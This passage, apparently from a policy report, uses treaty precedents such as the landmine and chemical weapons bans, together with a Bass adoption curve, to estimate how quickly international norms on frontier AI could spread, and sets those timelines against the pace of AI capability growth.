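Governments can also act quickly against such a small group. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Although the directive did not limit the models' development, it showed that a government can constrain a leading developer without new legislation.

But the same concentration gives the United States and China a veto. If either refuses to limit training, agreement among the other 191 UN members cannot replace its consent. The Netherlands and Taiwan have some leverage through the supply of chips, but both depend on the United States for their security and would be unlikely to use it against American companies. The companies also have influence, because governments rely on their knowledge to write workable rules.

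Each argument is right about a different stage of an agreement. Having few parties shortens the drafting once the main governments want a deal, as it did with the partial test ban in 1963, but it does not make governments want one. The advantage may also fade. Chinese developers are only slightly behind American ones and release many of their models for anyone to download, and no later agreement can recall those copies.

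### The conditions compared

The table applies the eight conditions to each norm as of early December 2026. "Weapons only" means that a red line meets the condition if it concerns biological weapons or the decision to use nuclear ones, but not if it limits AI research. The ratings are judgements, and adding them up would be misleading because the conditions differ in importance. For training limits, support from the critical states outweighs all the other conditions, while a duty to report incidents could begin to spread without those states' support.

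| Condition | Frameworks and incident reports | Outside testing | Duty to warn | Red lines | Verified training limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rule | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Weapons only | Partly |
| Bodily harm, short causal chain | No | No | No | Partly, for weapons | No |
| Fit with existing norms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weapons only | Weak |
| Respected early adopters | Yes | Partly | Partly | Weapons only | No |
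| Receptive moment | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Low cost | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Weapons only | No |
| Workable checking | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Mostly no | Not yet |
| Support from critical states | Partly | Partly, if voluntary | Partly | Weapons only | No |

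## What timelines do the precedents support?

The precedents suggest that an undemanding norm on frontier AI could bind a third of the world's states in about 3 to 12 years under present politics, or 2 to 9 years after a serious incident. Verified limits on training have no realistic date until the United States and China both accept inspections. After that, they could take one to ten years. These ranges are inferences from a small and varied set of cases and assume that the norm succeeds.

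### The intervals side by side

The table gives intervals in years, counted from the event in brackets. As before, 65 states are about a third of the world's total and 174 are 90% of today's UN membership. A dash marks a step that doesn't apply or has no firm date.

| Precedent | Start to text | Text to entry into force | Text to 65 states | Text to 174 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant on civil and political rights (drafting, late 1940s) | About 18 | 9.3 | 13.9 | 57.2 |
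| Partial test ban (fallout accident, 1954) | 9.4 | 0.2 | – | Not reached |
| Biological weapons (US renunciation, 1969) | About 2 | 3.5 | – | – |
| Women's convention | – | 1.7 | 5.1 | 23.5 |
| Torture convention | – | 2.5 | 7.3 | 39.3 |
| Nuclear accident warnings (Chernobyl, 1986) | 0.4 | 0.1 | About 7 | Not reached |
| Montreal Protocol (scientists' warning, 1974) | 13 | 1.3 | – | 22 at most |
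| Children's convention (drafting, 1979) | About 10 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| Chemical weapons (talks, 1968) | 24 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 13.0 |
| Landmines (campaign, 1992) | 4.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Not reached |
| Cluster munitions (failed talks, 2006) | 1.5 | 2.2 | – | Not reached |
| Pandemic agreement (Covid-19, 2019) | 5.4 | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| Anti-satellite pledge (Russian test, 2021) | 0.4 | – | Not reached | Not reached |
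| Autonomous weapons (campaign, 2013) | No text after 13.7 | – | – | – |
| Baruch Plan (Hiroshima, 1945) | Never | – | – | – |
| **Median** | **5.4** | **1.7** | **5.1** | **23.5** |
| **Range** | **0.4–24** | **0.1–9.3** | **1.1–13.9** | **5.4–57.2** |

The membership intervals for chemical weapons come from dates in OPCW's *States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention as at 16 June 2018* (2018). In October 1996 Hungary became the 65th state to ratify, and in September 2005 Vanuatu became the 174th.

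The medians cover only completed intervals with firm dates, so they make the process look faster than it was. Two efforts never produced a text, and counting their waits as longer than the median raises the median wait for a text from 5.4 years to 9.4.

The choice of starting date matters even more. Eight of the cases have a clear moment when the final talks opened or a reluctant power gave way, such as Canada's invitation to Ottawa or the Soviet acceptance of chemical inspections. The median time from that moment to an agreed text is under a year. Most of the delay in these cases came before governments were ready to negotiate seriously.

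Setting the threshold at a third of the states that existed at the time, instead of 65 states, makes little difference. According to UN treaty records, the number of parties to the children's convention passed a third of the UN's 159 members in October 1990, about three months before it reached 65.

Declared support can grow much faster than treaty membership. About 60 governments supported the landmine ban in May 1997. According to lagen.nu, a Swedish legal website, 97 signed a declaration in Brussels on 27 June calling for a conference to negotiate the treaty. Another 20 months passed before 65 states had ratified it.

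### Matching precedents to norms

A median across all 15 cases would be a poor forecast for any one norm, because a duty to report accidents has little in common with a ban on chemical weapons. Each norm needs its own reference class of similar past cases. The best criteria for choosing those cases are how much a rule demands of governments and whether it needs inspectors, since those features separated most of the fast cases from the slow ones.

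Requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports spread through national laws, without a common treaty. Women's suffrage spread the same way, but it took a century, during which the number of states changed greatly. The anti-satellite pledge is a closer match in one respect, because each government acts alone and gives up little, but it stalled at about a fifth of states. Neither precedent provides a usable time interval, so the range for this norm has to be estimated from an adoption curve.

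A duty to warn other governments is comparable to the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents. Both require little until something goes wrong, and neither needs foreign inspectors. The landmine ban supports a faster estimate of how quickly states might join, because its campaigners pressed governments to ratify.

Outside testing would interfere with an industry's products, as the Montreal Protocol did, and would set safety standards for a hazardous technology, as the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety did.

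Proposed red lines for AI need two sets of precedents. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons resembles the 1972 convention on those weapons, because most governments see little to gain from them. A ban on AI research without human oversight would restrict work that leading companies and governments value. The better precedents for that ban, and for verified limits on training, are the Baruch Plan and the efforts to restrict autonomous and chemical weapons. The partial test ban is a poor guide to training limits because countries could detect nuclear explosions in the air from a distance, and training is harder to detect that way.

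### An adoption curve

A simple curve shows how independent decisions and imitation combine. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published it in 1969 to forecast sales of new products. If F(t) is the share of states that have adopted a norm after t years, then:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Here p is the yearly rate at which states adopt for reasons of their own, and q is how strongly earlier adopters influence the rest. A state that has not yet adopted does so at a yearly rate of p + qF, where F is the share of states that already have. Early adoptions therefore come mostly from states acting for their own reasons, and imitation becomes the main cause as F grows.

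| Assumption | p | q | Years to one-third | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case | 0.01 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 12.0 |
| Lasting shock | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Shock that fades after a year | 0.1, then 0.01 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| Stronger pull | 0.01 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Fitted to the chemical weapons ban | 0.06 | 0.23 | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| Fitted to the children's convention | 0.34 | 0.15 | 1.1 | 5.4 |

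The values in the first four rows are illustrative and don't come from data. They show that a shock mainly shortens the time it takes the first third of states to adopt the norm. Even a shock that fades after a year saves about three years, because the states it brings in keep attracting others.

The last two rows use the pair of values that best fits each treaty's record, with time counted from when the text was agreed. Two values can always be made to fit two dates, so the match alone proves little. A third date provides a modest check on the children's convention curve, which implies about 161 parties by March 1994. The United Nations' *States Parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1994) lists 155.

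Both fitted values of q are less than half the illustrative 0.5, and the other human rights treaties also suggest a weaker cascade than in the illustrative case. If states ignored one another completely, reaching 90% would take 5.7 times as long as reaching a third, whatever the value of p. In the illustrative case, it takes only 1.9 times as long. For the five treaties with both dates, the ratio ranges from 3.1 to 5.4, which is closer to independent decisions than to a strong cascade.

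That does not prove that states ignored one another. The curve treats every state as equally willing to join, but in practice keen states join first and reluctant ones later, which slows the final stage. It also leaves out holdouts. If 15% of states never join, which is close to the landmine ban's record, the illustrative case takes 6.9 years to reach a third of all states and never reaches 90%. The curve also treats the United States and Tuvalu alike, so it can't be used to estimate when a critical state will join.

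### Are norms spreading faster?

Finnemore and Sikkink suggested in 1998 that norms were spreading much faster by the end of the twentieth century. They wrote that women's suffrage took eighty years to emerge and another forty to cascade, while the norm against violence towards women went from emergence to cascade in under twenty years. They thought the growth of international organisations, above all the United Nations, contributed by giving governments more occasions to negotiate.

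They offered this as a hypothesis, and two cases were too few to establish it. But the treaties of their time fit it fairly well. The table below orders seven treaties by the year negotiators agreed on the text.

| Treaty | Year of text | Years to 65 states |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant on civil and political rights | 1966 | 13.9 |
| Women's convention | 1979 | 5.1 |
| Torture convention | 1984 | 7.3 |
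| Nuclear accident warnings | 1986 | About 7 |
| Children's convention | 1989 | 1.1 |
| Chemical weapons | 1992 | 4.2 |
| Landmines | 1997 | 1.4 |

The end of the Cold War explains part of this improvement, since it brought new parties to several of the treaties at once.

The trend did not clearly continue. The cluster munitions treaty took longer to enter into force than the landmine ban, and the later efforts in the first table have stalled or remain unfinished. The best counterexample is the Paris climate agreement, which entered into force less than eleven months after its adoption in December 2015, with well over 65 parties. It let each government choose its own emissions target, so joining required less than one might expect of a climate treaty.

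States also began agreeing to fewer new multilateral treaties in the 2000s. *When Structures Become Shackles* (Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters, 2014) counted between 34 and 37 new treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General in each decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, but 20 in the 2000s. It found none for 2011 to 2013, although the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in April 2013.

Other records also show a decline, but its size varies. In France's database, multilateral treaties outside Europe fell from 206 in the 1990s to 90 in the 2000s, while the Dutch database shows a smaller drop, from 619 to 587. Buys (2014), in *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice*, found that the United States joined a record 105 multilateral treaties in the 1990s and 62 in the following decade.

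Pauwelyn and colleagues attribute the slowdown in new treaties partly to saturation, since treaties already cover many subjects, and partly to a preference for less formal arrangements. Saturation can't be the whole explanation, because governments have kept trying and failing to agree on new treaties. They have also turned to bodies such as the G20 and to nonbinding guidelines. Fields such as the internet and finance relied on informal rules from the start. The number of technical standards from the International Organization for Standardization rose from under 10,000 in 2000 to more than 19,000 by 2014.

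A fall in the number of treaties counts against the mechanism that Finnemore and Sikkink proposed, though it does not show that each treaty spreads more slowly. Pauwelyn and colleagues cite research by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Jessica Green and Robert Keohane, who found that growth in the formation of intergovernmental organisations slowed by about 20% in the first years of this century. States have not abandoned the existing ones. The Global Observatory's *Participation in the Multilateral System Has Held Steady over the Past Decade* (2024) reports stable participation but worsening results on peace, human rights and carbon emissions.

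The evidence supports the hypothesis only for declared support, which now spreads very quickly. More than 120 states co-sponsored the UN's first general resolution on AI within months of the Bletchley summit. Legal commitment, however, has not consistently sped up since the 1990s. Forecasts should therefore not assume that AI treaties will progress faster than the landmine ban did just because they come later.

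### Ranges for each norm

Each range depends on one of three situations, with its own starting point:

- **Present politics.** The United States goes on rejecting binding global rules. The clock starts when other governments begin organised work on a rule.
- **A serious incident.** An AI accident or attack does grave harm across borders. The clock starts with the incident.
- **A US–China agreement.** Both governments accept the norm in principle, including inspections if it needs them. The clock starts when they do.

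For frameworks and incident reports, the adoption curve can start from the 28 states that have adopted them so far. If p is 0.01 and q is between its two fitted values, 0.15 and 0.23, reaching 65 states would take about four to six years. But 27 of the 28 adopted through a single EU law. If the EU counts as one example to other governments instead of 27, the estimate rises to eight to ten years. Raising p to 0.1 for a year after an incident shortens the full range from four to ten years to two to five. A US–China agreement would have a similar effect if it raised q to 0.5, but that value is a guess.

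For three other norms, the ranges come from adding the time to agree a text to the time for 65 states to join.

| Norm | Text under present politics | Text after an incident | Text after a US–China agreement | Joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to warn | 2–4.9 | 0.4–2 | 0.1–0.5 | 1.4–7 |
| Red line on biological weapons | 2–4.9 | 0.4–2 | 0.1–0.5 | 1.4–4.2 |
| Outside testing | 8–13 | 2–8 | 0.5–5 | 4.2–7 |

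Governments took 2 years to agree on a text on biological weapons and 4.9 years to agree on one on landmines. The convention on nuclear accident warnings came 0.4 years after Chernobyl, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety came 8 years after the accident. The 13-year figure comes from the Montreal Protocol. The times after a US–China agreement are based on what followed the Soviet Union's changes of position on the test ban (0.1 years), biological weapons (0.5) and chemical weapons (5). The times for countries to join come from the treaties on landmines (1.4 years), chemical weapons (4.2) and nuclear accident warnings (7).

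Training limits need a different milestone, because 65 adopters would achieve little without the United States and China. For these limits and for red lines on AI research, the range is how long a rule would take to enter into force for both countries. The upper end comes from the chemical weapons ban, which entered into force almost ten years after the Soviet Union accepted inspections.

A two-sided deal could be much faster. In February 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered to negotiate separately on intermediate-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that December, with inspections on each other's territory, and it entered into force the following June, about 15 months after the offer. But inspectors could count missiles and watch soldiers destroy them, whereas engineers have yet to build many of the tools for checking AI training.

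The table gives the resulting ranges in years, rounded to whole numbers. Every entry is an inference, and none is a probability.

| Norm | Present politics | Serious incident | US–China agreement | Assumption that moves the range most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and incident reports | 4–10 | 2–5 | 2–5 | Whether the EU's members influence others as 27 examples or as one |
| Duty to warn | 3–12 | 2–9 | 2–8 | How quickly ordinary states ratify |
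| Red line on biological weapons | 3–9 | 2–6 | 2–5 | That no major power blocks a text |
| Outside testing | 12–20 | 6–15 | 5–12 | How long governments take to agree common rules |
| Training limits and red lines on AI research | No date | No date unless both governments change their minds | 1–10 | Whether both governments accept inspections |

An incident shortens most of the ranges because states agree on a text sooner, but it doesn't reliably speed up ratification. It took seven years for 65 states to join the convention on nuclear accidents. The lower ends of the ranges in the second column also require the right kind of incident, since most of the shocks considered earlier produced no quick agreement.

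Outside testing could spread through national laws instead of a treaty. Starting from no adopters, the adoption curve with the fitted values of q takes 11 to 14 years to reach a third of states, so national laws would not clearly be faster than a treaty. Governments could shorten that time by accepting one another's test results, since most states have no laboratory able to examine a frontier model.

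The third column depends on an event that can't be dated from the precedents. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI will remain unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make their competition stable and why mutual restraint would benefit them. The United States and the Soviet Union took more than twenty years after Hiroshima to reach such an understanding about the spread of nuclear weapons. China and the United States could reach one on AI sooner or not at all. Including this wait would lengthen every range in the column.

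The ranges for 65 states are also weak evidence of when the critical states would join. A US–China agreement could within weeks bind both governments to warn each other, years before 65 states had accepted the same duty.

### How far AI could advance in the meantime

AI is improving quickly compared with any of these intervals. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the time horizon of AI models is doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

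The landmine ban took 29 months from Canada's invitation to entry into force. At the current rate, AI's time horizon would double about eight times in that period, from 27 hours to about 6,900 hours, which is more than three years of full-time work.

| Step | Months | Doublings at the current rate | Doublings at half that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl to the text on warnings | 5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
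| Median text to entry into force | 20 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Ottawa invitation to entry into force | 29 | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| Chemical weapons text to entry into force | 56 | 15.5 | 7.8 |

Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and time horizons measure only some abilities, mostly on software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. A horizon 250 times as long would therefore not mean a model 250 times as capable in general. Still, even at half the present rate of progress, AI would be very different by the time a treaty as fast as the landmine ban took effect.

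The comparison matters most for rules that contain numbers. Scholefield and colleagues review proposals for AI treaties, including one whose members would meet at least once a year to revise the limit on training. At the current rate, time horizons would grow about tenfold between meetings a year apart. The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that governments may need to revise compute thresholds as often as "every couple of months". A treaty would have to leave those revisions to a technical body, because governments could not ratify an amendment every two months.

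Rules that do not depend on how much computing power trained an AI system would stay relevant for longer. One example is a duty to warn about a system that breaks into a foreign network. Negotiators could also write a general obligation into the treaty and put technical thresholds in lists that members can update separately, as the chemical weapons ban does.

Faster AI progress could make agreement easier, if more capable systems cause an incident that brings governments together, or harder, if they make each government less willing to stop. AI could also help diplomats draft and translate a text, but drafting was seldom the main obstacle in the precedents, where the longest delays came from governments that did not want the rule.

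### Can so few cases support a forecast?

Only seven treaties have a firm date for 65 states, and four of them concern human rights. The median is 5.1 years, and removing any one treaty leaves it between 4.7 and 6.1. But the range runs from about one year to fourteen, which is too wide to tell whether a norm would spread before the end of this decade or take until the 2040s. The reference classes for individual norms have only one to three cases each.

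The choice of precedents biases the estimates in a way that more calculation can't correct. Historians remember treaties that succeeded or failed dramatically and forget those that faded away. AI researchers also favour certain comparisons. Hatz found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, but states are unusually involved in the nuclear field, and inspectors can physically track its materials. A reader who thinks AI is more like the internet would expect informal standards to spread first and might not wait for a treaty.

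Hatz defends such comparisons because differences can be instructive too. If a nuclear arrangement worked only because uranium is hard to hide, negotiators can learn what an AI agreement would have to replace. That is a good reason to study the cases closely, but a weaker reason to apply their timelines to AI. The time countries took to join is probably the safest figure to borrow, because parliaments ratify treaties in much the same way whatever the subject.

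The intervals also measure adoption by states, but most of the candidate norms for frontier AI apply to companies first. Many leading developers published safety frameworks before any national law required them to assess severe risks, so companies' conduct could change years before a third of states had adopted a norm. Companies could also reverse course faster than states bound by a treaty, because a company can rewrite a voluntary promise in a day, while a state must usually give months of notice before leaving a treaty.
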